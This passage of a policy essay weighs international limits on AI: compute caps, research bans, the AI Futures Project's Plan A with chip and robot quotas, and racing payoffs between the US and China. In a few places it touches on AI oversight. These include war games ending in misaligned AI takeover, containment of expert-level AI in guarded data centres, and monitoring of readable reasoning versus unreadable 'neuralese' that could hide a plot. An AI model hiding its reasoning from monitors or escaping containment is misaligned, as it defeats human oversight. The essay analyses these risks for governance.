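That calculation assumes methods would keep improving at the same rate if training runs stopped growing, and there is good reason to doubt this. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the sources of an estimated 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. They removed improvements from a small model, one at a time and in combination. The improvements they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain in total. Including others they couldn't test brought the total to less than a hundredfold.

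Much of the missing gain seems to appear only with large amounts of compute. The researchers found that the older design that transformers replaced needed 7.9 times as much compute as transformers to reach a modest standard and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. By their extrapolation, the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data account for 88% of the progress they could explain, measured in logarithms. The benefits of both changes grow with scale.

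A hundredfold gain over 11 years is only about 1.5-fold a year. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that the apparent improvement would have been much smaller if compute had not grown. A cap on compute might therefore slow the algorithmic progress that erodes it. But the largest model in the experiments had only 29 million weights, so the results are weak evidence about what happens at 10²⁴ FLOP.

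The highest estimate points the other way. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute so far. This comes close to measuring how soon a small training run can match an earlier large one, which is what a regulator wants to know. But part of the gain may come from small models that learned from the output of larger ones, and Ho and colleagues excluded such models for that reason. Under a cap, small models could still learn from the large ones that already exist, but there would be no new, larger models to learn from. They might catch up with today's best models quickly and then improve much more slowly.

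| Yearly gain g | Basis | Years to a tenfold gain | Years to a hundredfold gain | Years until 10²⁴ FLOP does the work of 5 × 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Small-scale gains, Gundlach and colleagues | 5.7 | 11.4 | 15.3 |
| 3 | Scher and colleagues | 2.1 | 4.2 | 5.7 |
| 6 | Ho and colleagues | 1.3 | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| 60 | MIRI | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.5 |

AI workers could raise g further. If AI makes methods improve two to three times as fast, as Cotra's calculation for Anthropic implies, a g of 3 becomes 9 to 27. The tenfold gain then takes 8 to 13 months. A country that caps training but lets unlimited AI workers do AI research would therefore weaken its own cap.

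### Lowering the cap or limiting chips

The simplest response is to keep lowering the cap. At g = 3, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to 10²³ after about two years and to 10²² after about four. By then, 16 chips could exceed the cap in a week. The 16-chip threshold for monitoring would also have to fall, to about five chips after one year and one chip after two and a half. Companies could keep running their existing AI workers, but people training small, harmless models would increasingly need permission.

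Limiting the supply of chips directly limits the number of AI workers. The treaty would let factories keep making chips under supervision, but the United States and China could together limit yearly production to replacements and a modest expansion. Scher and colleagues also consider destroying existing chips and closing the factories. A country that broke the treaty might then need a decade or more to rebuild, giving other countries plenty of time to react. But destroying the chips would also eliminate the AI workforce, and Scher and colleagues weren't convinced the extra time was worth that loss.

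### Restricting the research itself

The cap stops eroding if neither compute nor methods can improve, so the treaty restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts research on better AI chips and ways to manufacture them, and on training AI across many scattered chips, which would be hard to detect. Countries couldn't let anyone fund, teach or publish research that the coalition prohibits. Work on particular uses, such as drug discovery or climate models, would remain legal.

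A strict research ban would also greatly slow growth in the number of AI workers. The number that can run at once is N = C / k(q), the available compute divided by what one worker needs. If C grows 2.6-fold a year while k(q) falls fivefold, the workforce grows 13-fold a year. With k(q) frozen, it grows 2.6-fold at most, and probably less because the treaty would also stop chips from improving.

A ban on recursive self-improvement, which Representative Casar called for in November 2026, is narrower because it would restrict who does the research but not what people may discover. If it covered only AI that develops its successor entirely without people, it would probably change little at first, because people still choose the questions and judge the answers. If it covered all substantial use of AI in AI research, progress might slow to its earlier pace. At g = 3, a compute cap would still weaken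 by a factor of ten every 2.1 years. Companies could run as many AI workers as they liked in other jobs, though somebody would have to check that a programmer's AI assistant wasn't working on the next model.

Daniel Kokotajlo suggested a milder rule in the interview with 80,000 Hours. He said that leading developers now use perhaps half of their compute for research and training, and that a government could require them to use only 20% for this and 80% for serving customers. He guessed that this would slow AI progress by 25% or perhaps 50%, and make AI slightly cheaper to use. Inspectors would only need to know roughly what kind of work each data centre was doing.

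Of all these measures, this one most clearly trades capability for a larger number of AI workers. A company with 100 units of compute would cut its research compute from 50 units to 20, leaving 80 for customers instead of 50, enough to run 60% more AI workers at once. In Cotra's formula, the pace of research depends on the square root of labour times compute, so better methods would arrive about 37% more slowly if the amount of research labour stayed the same. That is within Kokotajlo's range. The slowdown would be greater if much of the labour came from AI workers running on the same 20 units.

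The rule doesn't set a fixed limit, because 20% of a growing total also grows. If a company's compute grows 2.6-fold a year, its research division is back to its old size after about a year. The rule would also have to specify how to count AI workers the company uses itself. Otherwise, a developer could call its own research department a customer.

### What inspectors could check

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines 28 ways to check that nobody is doing forbidden research. Small experiments are the hardest to detect. Scher cites a finding that about half of the new methods in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 came from work that needed fewer than eight H100s. The treaty would let anyone own 16 without monitoring, and Scher knows of no reliable way to find every such cluster in the world.

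Many ideas that do well in a small experiment fail in a big one, so researchers eventually need a lot of chips to find out which ones work, and larger tests are easier to notice. Inspectors could check the training code on declared chips for methods that nobody knew before the ban, perhaps with AI doing most of the reading. A secret laboratory might still discover something, but it couldn't use the discovery in a large declared data centre without showing it to the inspectors. It could use it in a secret data centre, which Scher considers the most difficult problem of all.

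Inspectors could also monitor researchers. Perhaps tens of thousands of them matter for the most advanced AI, few enough for governments to interview many of them and keep track of where they work. Whistleblowers would be especially useful for exposing secret projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010.

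Scher guesses that criminalizing the research would cut the effort put into it to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If progress slowed in proportion, a tenfold gain that takes 2.1 years at g = 3 would take between 21 and 210 years. Scher calls the guess speculative, and it is least convincing if AI can replace the researchers who quit.

AI researchers are harder to police than human ones, because anyone with the weights can copy them and they need few chips. Companies could scan everything their AI workers read and write for signs of forbidden research, as many already do for attempts to make biological weapons. But users might disguise the work, and a company would struggle to prove to foreign inspectors that the scan covered all its chips. Another option is to make the AI workers bad at research. Scher mentions a rule capping computer code at 5% of a model's training data. Such a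 model would probably also be bad at ordinary programming, which is one of the jobs where large numbers of AI workers do best.

Governments could start soon with whistleblower schemes, interviews and ordinary intelligence work, but most checks on chips need more development. Scher is unsure how easy a research ban would be to verify overall.

### Scientific freedom and surveillance

Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea. One problem is that researchers often can't tell where an idea will lead. Another is that the coalition could change which research is forbidden, so a project that was legal when it began might become a crime partway through.

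American courts might also object. A 1946 law makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, creates it, and whether that is constitutional remains unsettled. In 1979 the government tried to stop The Progressive magazine from printing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

In reply, Scher and colleagues argue that the ban would be narrow, and that scientists have accepted limits before. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, biologists agreed not to do certain dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA, such as cloning DNA that contains toxin genes. The precedent is imperfect because the Asilomar guidelines were voluntary, whereas the treaty's rules would carry penalties.

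Limits on compute could also slow AI safety research. Kokotajlo described war games in which governments drastically cut the compute for AI development. Few people could work with advanced AI, so alignment research made little progress in several years. Then a new administration lifted the restrictions, developers raced to superintelligence, and misaligned AI took over. This happened in about two of roughly 100 games. War games are weak evidence, but the problem is real enough that a cap probably needs an exception for safety research. Inspectors would then have to distinguish safety research from the research the cap forbids.

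Surveillance is the other main objection. Scher considers measures such as monitoring software on researchers' work computers, lie detectors and secure offices without personal phones, but warns that governments could misuse some of them for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Aguirre's scheme is less intrusive, since chips could report how much they compute without revealing any data, but he admits that at the national level it "looks a lot like a nationalization of computation".

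Scher and colleagues answer that having no treaty would be worse, because perhaps one to ten people would then control superintelligence. This argument is persuasive only if superintelligence is coming soon and would obey whoever built it. People who expect AI to develop slowly would see new government powers with little benefit.

The website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, a 2025 book that argues for a ban, gives another reply. *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?* argues that governments already prohibit chemical weapons, and that adding one more technology to the list wouldn't make them totalitarian. It says a ban need be no more intrusive than nuclear controls, because advanced AI still takes an extraordinary number of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. But it also concedes that in ten years people might do meaningful AI development on a laptop, if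 chips and methods keep improving. The surveillance objection is therefore much stronger against a compute cap that governments allow to weaken as chips and methods improve, since inspectors would eventually have to check home computers to enforce it.

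## A shared ceiling that rises by stages, with quotas on numbers

A fixed limit on AI soon becomes unsuitable. A compute cap allows more capable AI every year as methods improve, and a ban on certain abilities stays in force even if researchers learn to make them safe. Governments could instead set the limit low and raise it in steps as they learn to control more capable AI. In 2023, OpenAI suggested an early form of this, an agreed yearly rate of growth in capability, backed by a new international organisation. It didn't name a rate or say how to measure one. A rate chosen in advance would also keep raising the limit in years when safety research made no progress.

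*AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, is far more detailed. It has over a dozen supplements and tells a year-by-year story in which the United States and China agree on how capable AI may become, and later on how many chips and robots each country may add. The ceiling on capability rises through the early 2030s, then stays at expert level until researchers have solved alignment.

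### Recommendation and forecast

The AI Futures Project calls the plan "a recommendation, not a prediction", but Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that his team made a handful of main recommendations, and that readers should treat nearly everything else in the story as a guess about what would follow if governments adopted them. American decisions are an exception. Alexander explains on Astral Codex Ten that the story assumes the United States makes good decisions, while other countries act as they realistically would. Kokotajlo's team gives anything like Plan A a 5% to 20% chance of happening.

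Many readers had trouble telling the two apart, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, and Kokotajlo accepts that his team could have been clearer. Roughly, the parts divide like this:

| Part of Plan A | Recommendation or forecast |
|---|---|
| No runaway automation of AI research | Recommendation |
| Publication of all research on training AI | Recommendation |
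| Many companies and countries with similarly capable AI | Recommendation |
| A way to destroy chips that countries add after the deal | Recommendation |
| Quotas on chips and robots | Mostly forecast |
| 8% of Americans in paid work | Forecast |
| A citizens' dividend | Recommendation |
| A smaller dividend for foreigners than for Americans | Forecast |
| Superintelligence in 2040 | Forecast, if alignment research succeeds |

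The limits on capability are therefore much more central to the plan than the limits on numbers. Kokotajlo says the quotas aren't a core principle, but he expects governments to want them once they see how fast the economy is growing.

### The deal

In the story, AI becomes the main issue of the 2028 US presidential election, and in 2029 the new president makes a deal with China. (Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then ask China to do the same.) Both countries stop developing AI for about six months while they install monitoring equipment in data centres. Development then resumes, but nobody may let AI automate AI research at full speed, because the resulting feedback loop could carry AI past any ceiling before governments could react.

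Companies also have to publish nearly everything about how they train their models, including designs, training methods and logs of what their training data centres do. A company that finds a better method can't keep it secret, so it has less reason to race for one. Other companies and countries can catch up, which Kokotajlo's team wants because it fears that one company or government might otherwise own the only large AI workforce. Some of Kokotajlo's co-authors thought ordinary audits would be enough, but he doesn't trust auditors enough to rely on audits alone.

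If the deal collapses, each side can destroy the data centres that the other has built since the deal began. Each country regulates its own companies, without a global regulator, and the others can see what it allows.

The plan is meant to keep customers' conversations with AI private, but its strongest guarantee would cover few chips. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), a critique of the plan, points out that only 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide could run under a rule that the operator keeps no record of what customers ask. Another 100 million could run under a weaker, probabilistic version of the rule, and up to 100 billion with no such rule. At those limits, about one chip in a million would be fully private. Kokotajlo replied that the plan would still work with a much larger private share.

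### Raising the ceiling

From the early 2030s the two governments raise the ceiling at the same time and at the same rate. Existing companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek still train the models, and people everywhere can use them. The public versions are designed to be bad at AI research, so customers can't easily use them to develop AI above the ceiling.

Alexander thinks the ceiling should rise at a moderate pace. If it rises too quickly, developers may lose control of an AI, or society may be unable to cope. If it rises too slowly, the deal may collapse, a covert project may overtake the legal ones, or chips and methods may improve so much that anyone with university equipment could train a dangerous model.

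Most of the permitted progress comes from training larger models with more compute. Companies may still look for better methods, but they must publish them, and the countries in the deal decide which are too dangerous to use. A compute cap does roughly the opposite, limiting compute while letting methods improve.

Kokotajlo's team prefers larger models because they might be easier to watch. Today's reasoning models think in writing. Kokotajlo compares such a model to a person who keeps forgetting everything and has to rely on notes, so anyone who reads the notes has a fair chance of discovering a plot. A model could instead carry its thoughts forward as long strings of numbers that people couldn't read, which researchers call neuralese. Kokotajlo assumes, for the sake of argument, that neuralese is five times as efficient, so a developer who avoided it would need five times as much compute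 to reach the same capability. In the scenario, the world's compute grows by about that much in a year during the early 2030s.

Regulators have to decide at each step whether a new model is safe enough. Kokotajlo thinks Plan A would most likely fail here, with regulators approving a dangerous AI by mistake. He worries most about the first few years, when regulators would have little experience and scientists would have had little time to study the published research. The judgements would therefore be hardest in those years, although the AI being judged would also be at its weakest.

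### The halt at expert level

In the mid-2030s the ceiling stops at what the plan calls top-expert-dominating AI, which is at least as good as the best human experts in almost every profession and is also cheaper and faster. Without the deal, developers in the scenario would have reached this level in 2030. Kokotajlo considers AI at this level strong enough to transform the economy but weak enough for people to control. Safety depends mainly on containing the AI workers in guarded data centres.

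One reader of Mowshowitz doubts that any government could hold AI at this level for long. The reader argues that if millions of AI workers as able as the mathematician John von Neumann worked throughout the economy, people would lose control whatever the rules were, and superintelligence would arrive within a few years. A defender of the plan asked who would build it, since governments would watch all legal research and any illegal project would be short of chips. That is a reasonable answer to the worry about secret research, but it is less convincing if the reader's real worry is that regulators would come to depend on the AI workers they regulate.

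The halt has no fixed end and can go on indefinitely if alignment research fails. In the scenario, the research succeeds, and around 2040 governments give AI the final say over a few especially dangerous decisions, but only once they are very sure that the AI is aligned. People would still make policy. A president could still set taxes, for example, but if someone seized power and tried to launch nuclear missiles, an AI would refuse.

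Superintelligence has to meet an even higher standard, because a method that works on expert-level AI may fail on a far smarter one. The scenario's AIs meet that standard soon after the handover, but Alexander says this is only for the sake of the story. If the AIs said they needed until 2100 to be sure, he thinks people should let them take that long.

It is strange for a capability limit to lead to this handover, since many people want a limit so that humans keep such decisions. Richard Ngo, who helped critique the plan while the team was writing it, would prefer a slower handover, and Mowshowitz writes that he and the team would too. The AIs would also have to reason well about what people ought to value. In an online discussion, a member of the AI Futures Project admitted that this might be very difficult and wished the team had thought about it more carefully. The plan's main answer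 is that many people would have worked with roughly human-level AI for years before anyone had to decide.

### Why Plan A also limits numbers

Once the ceiling stops rising, the number of AI workers becomes the main thing that can still grow. The human population grows by about one percent a year, but Kokotajlo expects the population of AI workers to grow as fast as factories can make chips and robots, which might mean doubling once or twice a year.

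At first this hardly matters, because AI workers do only a small part of the work. Suppose they produce 1% of an economy's output, and their output quadruples every year while the rest grows by 3%. The whole economy then grows by 6% in the first year, 14% in the second, 42% in the third and 113% in the fourth. A government that waited until growth looked alarming might have a year or two to respond.

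Unequal growth between rivals is the more serious danger. Alexander imagines that the American economy grows by 150% a year and the Chinese economy by 100%, so the ratio of American to Chinese output rises by a factor of 2.5 / 2, or 1.25, each year. If the two economies start out equal, the American one would be about nine times as large after ten years (1.25¹⁰), and the United States could easily crush China even though neither country had broken the capability ceiling. A much smaller gap would matter too. Growth of 85% against 75% would leave one economy about 1.7 times the size of the other after ten years.

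A ceiling on capability alone doesn't stop a country from gaining military strength by building more robots. An army of 100 million robots is far stronger than an army of 10 million equally capable ones. A government that feared falling behind might also be tempted to break the ceiling to catch up, so a limit on numbers helps protect the limit on capability.

The countries in the deal therefore confine AI-driven industry to special economic zones, where they can all monitor what the factories make. This also helps them catch anyone who uses the same tools to make biological weapons. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told the news site Semafor, but he argued that people have to avoid the risks if they want to enjoy the abundance.

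### Permits for chips and robots

The quotas work like the permits some governments use to limit pollution. Each country has a cap, and a company that wants to add compute or robots must hold permits for them. Buteau explains in *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* that governments auction the permits and give much of the money to the public. Because companies can trade permits, the robots should go to whoever can make the most money with them.

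In the scenario, the caps let the production of compute and robots grow fourfold a year. In 2032 the American caps are 80 million robots and the equivalent of 5 billion H100 chips. Carl Shulman roughly equates one H100 with one brain, which would make this about 15 brains' worth of computation for every American. Demand is so strong that a permit for one robot costs around $200,000. If the robot worked around the clock for five years, the permit would add about $4.60 to its hourly cost, so even this price wouldn't stop employers from replacing many people.

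The quotas count chips rather than AI workers, which makes sense because an operator can use the same chips to run a few fast workers or many slow ones. Webull's *New Think Tank Forecast Sparks Jim Chanos' SpaceX Jab* quotes a passage from the scenario that describes 60 million AI agents in 2033, all running continuously at 20 times human speed. Measured only in hours, their work would equal that of about 5 billion full-time employees, so a quota that counted them as 60 million workers would miss most of it.

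Counting chips doesn't fix the number of AI workers. If researchers halved the compute that a permitted AI worker needs, companies could run twice as many on the same permits. Plan A reduces this problem by restricting new methods, but it doesn't remove it. Robots might be even harder to count, because a factory could replace ten robots with one large machine that has twenty arms.

Ordinary computers don't need permits at first. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains that this might change if consumer hardware production seemed likely to reach about twice today's level. Governments could then extend the permits to home computers, or require manufacturers to redesign consumer chips so that nobody can train AI on them.

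The quotas would also change each country's share of the world's compute. According to Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, by Tom Davidson, the American share falls from 80% before the deal to 35% in 2040. China's rises from 8% to 20%, and the rest of the world's from 12% to 45%.

### Fourfold production and one doubling a year

Two of the plan's figures seem to conflict. The caps allow chip and robot production to grow fourfold a year, yet Kokotajlo says they limit the economy to doubling about once a year.

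The figures differ partly because the cap applies to what chip and robot factories make, while the doubling refers to the output of the whole economy. Quadrupling the robots doesn't quadruple the supply of land, metal or electricity, so output grows more slowly than the number of machines. In the scenario, the economy grows by about 85% a year in 2032 and 2033, just under a doubling each year.

The very fast growth in chips also ends early, according to a supplement to the plan that Davidson cites. The world's stock of compute grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033, but only 1.3- to 2-fold a year from 2034 to 2040, which is compatible with an economy that at most doubles each year. The doubling therefore describes the decade as a whole better than the fourfold cap, which describes the early 2030s. In the AI Futures Project's economic model, world output grows about 200-fold during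 the 2030s, an average of 70% a year.

All these numbers depend on AI workers being able to do nearly every job and on robots spreading very quickly. If physical work stays as hard to speed up as Kording and Marinescu expect, growth would be much slower and the quotas might never restrict anything. Mowshowitz thinks the growth forecasts are optimistic, but agrees with others that slower growth wouldn't change the recommendations much. That seems right for the capability ceiling but less so for the quotas, because the main reason for them is that growth could be dangerously fast.

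### Jobs and the citizens' dividend

In the scenario, only 8% of Americans have paid work by 2036 or 2037, compared with about 60% of adults today. The AI that replaces them is no better than the best human experts, so limiting capability to expert level would do almost nothing to protect jobs. A tight enough quota could protect some jobs, but the scenario's quotas are far too loose.

Most of the permit money goes to adult Americans as a citizens' dividend. Published accounts differ on the amount, with Webull reporting $45,000 a person in 2032 and $1 million by 2035, and Alexander giving $25,000 in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035. Alexander's figures allow for an extreme fall in prices, and the government ties the payment to the supply of compute, so neither set of figures is quite equivalent to the same amounts today.

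The early payments are at least plausible within the scenario. If the government sold permits for all 80 million robots at $200,000 each, it would raise $16 trillion, or about $59,000 for each of roughly 270 million adults. That would cover a $45,000 dividend even without revenue from chip permits.

The later payments are harder to believe. At $1.6 million each, they would total about $430 trillion a year, well over ten times current US output. Alexander's dividend also grows 64-fold between 2033 and 2035, while an economy that doubled every year would grow only fourfold. Perhaps the adjustment for falling prices explains the difference. The safer conclusion is only that permits could raise a great deal of money if AI workers did most of the work.

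Kokotajlo's team recommends a dividend and some aid for people in other countries. It predicts that Americans would give foreigners less than they gave themselves, although Kokotajlo would like the payments to become equal in the long run. He expects people to enjoy the wealth but find the period "bewildering and scary", because politics and beliefs would change much faster than people are used to.

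### The dispute over an AI that learns on the job

One episode in the scenario shows how governments would decide what the ceiling allows. In 2031 a Chinese company gets promising early results in continual learning, which would let an AI worker pick up new skills on the job from a little data. An AI auditor could get to know a client's books over a few weeks, as a new employee does. Since companies have to publish their research, people all over the world soon notice.

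The method could be worth a lot of money, but it would undermine the ceiling, because regulators judge whether a model is safe by studying it before anyone uses it. A model that keeps learning could pass every test in March and be well above the ceiling by May. Any covert project could also copy the method.

In the scenario, China's regulators think the research is fine, but American regulators find it frightening and want to ban it. The US president calls Xi Jinping, and the two leaders bargain, yell and threaten each other. Xi finally agrees to ban this kind of AI if the United States does too, and the regulators work out the details. Governments generally end up banning whatever most countries consider unsafe, with each country's opinion weighted by its bargaining power.

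*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A is only half a deal. Countries normally sign agreements to narrow what they have to fight over. The World Trade Organization, for example, has a procedure for settling trade disputes that is meant to produce a different result from a contest of strength. Plan A would let the two countries see each other's research and destroy each other's data centres, but it has no procedure for anything in between. The paper asks whether the plan is for them to go through something like the Cuban Missile Crisis at regular intervals.

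The critic also doubts that bargaining power leads to wise decisions. In the scenario, the countries keep making the choices Kokotajlo's team favors, such as halting at expert level, but nothing in the process makes those choices likely. Adding a decision procedure would be hard because, with only two main parties, nobody could break a tie, and neither would want to give that power to other countries.

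Kokotajlo replied for the AI Futures Project that the team had debated how much structure to include and still thought it had made the best choice, but would gladly adopt a better procedure if someone proposed one. Even without one, he argued, open research and case-by-case bargaining would be a significant improvement on the present. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, he compared the arrangement to the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War. The two countries distrusted and spied on each other, but their staffs talked constantly about who would do what. Kokotajlo imagines hundreds of American and Chinese officials working like this and hopes they would gradually develop more formal rules.

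The critic answered that governments might never sign such a loose agreement, because leaders would be accepting a definite danger, that their greatest rival could cripple their economy, to avoid a vague and uncertain one. The critic has the stronger argument. Kokotajlo may well be right that the deal would be better than no deal, but it only helps if both countries join. The wartime comparison is also weaker than it looks, because the allies had an obvious common enemy, whereas American and Chinese regulators in the scenario disagree about whether there is any danger at all.

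Plan A could settle part of the problem by requiring both governments to consent to any change, as MIRI's draft treaty does for larger training runs. The ceiling would then stay where it was, and continual learning would stay illegal, until both agreed. The leaders wouldn't need to threaten each other to keep the ban. But either government could block a higher ceiling for reasons unrelated to safety, such as a belief that its rival was gaining more from AI. The rule also wouldn't help if the two sides disagreed about whether someone had already broken it.

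### A long shutdown

The AI Futures Project sketches several other courses, including three in which the United States keeps racing China, with or without some safety rules or sabotage. The main alternative that stops the race is Plan S, for "shut it all down". In the version Kokotajlo describes, nobody may create more capable AI, but companies can keep using the models they have and build data centres to run more copies. This separates capability from the number of AI workers even more sharply than Plan A does.

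It is also much simpler. Governments wouldn't need to agree on how quickly to raise the ceiling, and regulators wouldn't have to judge a series of new models. Kokotajlo concedes that it might be the better plan for preventing anyone from using AI to seize power.

His main objection is that Plan S probably wouldn't last. Arms control agreements tend to hold for years or a few decades, and when this one ended the race would resume. Researchers would have had only the old models to study, whereas under Plan A they would at least have spent the time learning to align more capable ones. A covert project would also be a bigger threat under Plan S, because it would eventually overtake legal projects that weren't allowed to advance. Under Plan A, those projects could speed up just enough to stay ahead. Plan S would also give up the cures and wealth that expert-level AI workers might bring.

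The choice depends largely on how long a deal would hold. Kokotajlo says he might switch to Plan S if he became convinced that countries could keep an agreement stable for decades. In the discussion of Mowshowitz's article, his team estimates a chance of about 50% that its own Plan A deal would collapse or badly weaken by the time a covert project could reach expert level, or by 2040. Someone who thinks that more capable AI would be little help with alignment, or would be too dangerous to experiment with, also has a good reason to prefer Plan S.

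### Fewer chips instead of fewer new methods

Another alternative, which some of the plan's readers call Plan A*, keeps much of Plan A but restricts the supply of chips. Methods could still improve, but more slowly, because researchers would have less compute for experiments. Supporters hope this could delay superintelligence by 15 to 30 years.

Davidson makes the most careful case for something close to this, but warns that the data centres built under Plan A would make a collapse of the deal more dangerous. Under the plan, the world's compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute would make a runaway burst of AI progress about five times as fast. If the deal collapsed in 2033, the burst would therefore be about 25 times as fast as it would have been without the deal, or about 600 times as fast if it collapsed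 in 2040. A burst that would have taken a year might take two weeks in 2033, or less than a day in 2040.

Plan A calls for destroying the new chips if the deal fails, but Davidson doubts that leaders would do it. By then, most of the physical economy might depend on the chips, factories and robots they were supposed to destroy. Leaders wouldn't have to destroy the extra chips if nobody had built them. Kokotajlo agrees that a collapse of the deal would then be less dangerous, since building chips takes a long time.

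The disadvantage is that capability would have to rise through better methods, perhaps including neuralese, and these might make the resulting AI harder to understand. Methods also leak to covert projects more easily than chips do. Davidson isn't sure which approach is safer, but would start by restricting chips because that is easier to reverse. A government that changed its mind could build more data centres, whereas one that had started with Plan A would have to persuade companies to tear theirs down.

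Restricting chips would also leave the world with far fewer AI workers. Better methods could still let each chip run more of them, but if developers used those methods to make AI more capable, the number might hardly grow. The three plans therefore trade capability for numbers in quite different ways:

| Plan | Capability | Number of AI workers | Most attractive if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Rises by steps, then halts at expert level | Grows very fast, within quotas | A deal would last ten or twenty years and more capable AI would help with alignment |
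| Plan S | Stays where it is | Grows as companies build data centres | A deal would last for decades |
| Plan A* | Rises slowly through better methods | Grows slowly because chips are scarce | Leaders probably wouldn't destroy their chips if a deal collapsed |

Plan A* also looks better if methods improve slowly when compute isn't growing, as small experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest. If methods kept improving quickly on a fixed stock of chips, the plan would gain much less time.

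In some circumstances, none of these plans would make sense. Kokotajlo says that if a ten-year slowdown meant simply trusting China not to cheat, he would want something faster. Mowshowitz thinks superintelligence is probably close, and writes that anyone who disagrees should oppose Plan A and say so plainly.

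## Whether rival states could agree to a limit and keep it

Kokotajlo wouldn't want a slowdown that relied on trusting China, and Chinese officials presumably feel the same way about trusting the United States. Each government would have to believe that it gains more from a limit than from racing, and that it would find out in time if the other side started racing.

### What each side gains by racing

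Suppose two equally advanced states each decide whether to keep to a capability limit or race to superintelligence. If both keep to the limit, each gets 6 points (all the scores here are invented). If only one races, it gets 8 and the other gets 0. If both race, each has an even chance of getting the 8 but loses 1 point to the contest either way, so each averages 3.

| | B keeps to the limit | B races |
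|---|---|---|
| A keeps to the limit | A 6, B 6 | A 0, B 8 |
| A races | A 8, B 0 | A 3, B 3 |

Whatever B does, A scores more by racing, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 3 when they could have had 6. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise doesn't solve it because each side gains by breaking the promise.

These scores assume that whoever builds superintelligence stays in control of it. Suppose instead that any race has a chance p of ending with AI out of control, which gives both states −10. Racing alone is then worth 8(1 − p) − 10p, or 8 − 18p, which is less than 6 once p is above about 11%. At a p of 20%, the scores look like this:

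| | B keeps to the limit | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps to the limit | A 6, B 6 | A −2, B 4.4 |
| A races | A 4.4, B −2 | A 0.4, B 0.4 |

Neither state now gains by being the first to leave the deal. But a state that expects the other to race still does better by racing too, so two governments that both fear superintelligence can end up racing out of distrust. With these numbers, a state should keep to the limit only if it is more than 60% sure that the other will.

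Inspections can supply that confidence. They can also make a limit stable between governments that aren't very afraid. Suppose inspectors catch a cheat with probability d, early enough for the other state to race as well. If nobody fears losing control, the cheat expects 8(1 − d) + 3d, which falls below 6 when d is above 40%. The more the two governments fear losing control, the less they need from their inspectors:

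| Chance that a race ends in loss of control | Chance of catching a cheat that makes the limit stable |
|---|---|
| 0% | 40% |
| 5% | 23% |
| 10% | 4% |
| Above 11% | None needed |

A state with a large lead may prefer racing to a deal, and inspections can't fix that. If A would win a race 90% of the time and nobody fears losing control, A expects 6.2 from an open race and only 6 from the deal. B expects slightly less than zero from the race and would gladly sign. If the chance of losing control is 20%, A's expected payoff from racing drops to about 3, and A wants the deal too.

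Kokotajlo, writing for the AI Futures Project, made the same point when he told a critic that the side falling behind will usually have more reason to want a deal. There may then be no terms that both sides would accept. One commentator whom Mowshowitz discusses in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* thinks China might accept equality with the United States in AI but never a deal that locked in American superiority, and another expects the United States to insist on staying ahead. Mowshowitz agrees that finding acceptable terms would be difficult, but notes that many treaties looked impossible until the pressure for them was strong enough.

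China may also not think it is losing. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* puts the American lead in AI models at perhaps eight months, and points out that China is ahead in batteries, electricity, industrial robots and much else. If China is confident and sees itself as rising, it might not see why it needs such an invasive agreement. Kokotajlo conceded that this would weaken his team's argument about China's motives, but said that if China caught up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal.

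### How much time a lead can buy

Democracies could also slow down without China. Amodei wants AI companies in democratic countries to coordinate first, and governments to then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Amodei also wants the United States to keep its lead, so democracies acting alone can slow down only by as much as they are ahead.

Slowing down instead of stopping doesn't give the leader a longer delay. If the leader is eight months ahead and stops completely, its rival catches up in eight months. If the leader moves at half speed, the lead lasts 16 months, but in that time the leader makes eight months' worth of normal progress. In both cases, the leader ends up eight months behind where it would have been at full speed. Amodei thinks an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, but an eight-month lead can't provide that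 much time.

The calculation assumes that the rival's speed doesn't depend on the leader's. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that Chinese progress largely piggybacks on American progress, so slowing the United States would slow China too. If copying accounts for half of China's progress and American companies go at half speed, China slows by a quarter, the lead lasts 32 months, and the delay doubles to 16. A one-year delay would require copying to account for a third of Chinese progress, and a two-year delay two thirds. Nobody seems to have measured the real share, and it would probably shrink as the gap closed and there was less to copy.

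The other way to gain time is to lengthen the lead, which would give the leader more room to slow down. Anthropic argued in May 2026 that democracies hold a substantial lead in compute and should stop making it easier for China to catch up. But a longer lead would also make the leader less interested in a shared limit, as in the payoff example, and Chinese officials might reasonably conclude that the United States was preparing to win.

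The Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* argues, in reply to Amodei, that if the risks are as large as he describes, governance must extend beyond one coalition. It proposes a United Nations process on verification and a body with authority to restrict the most dangerous systems. Such a body might have more legitimacy than a coalition of democracies, but it could restrict American or Chinese AI only if those two governments let it.

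### What governments have agreed so far

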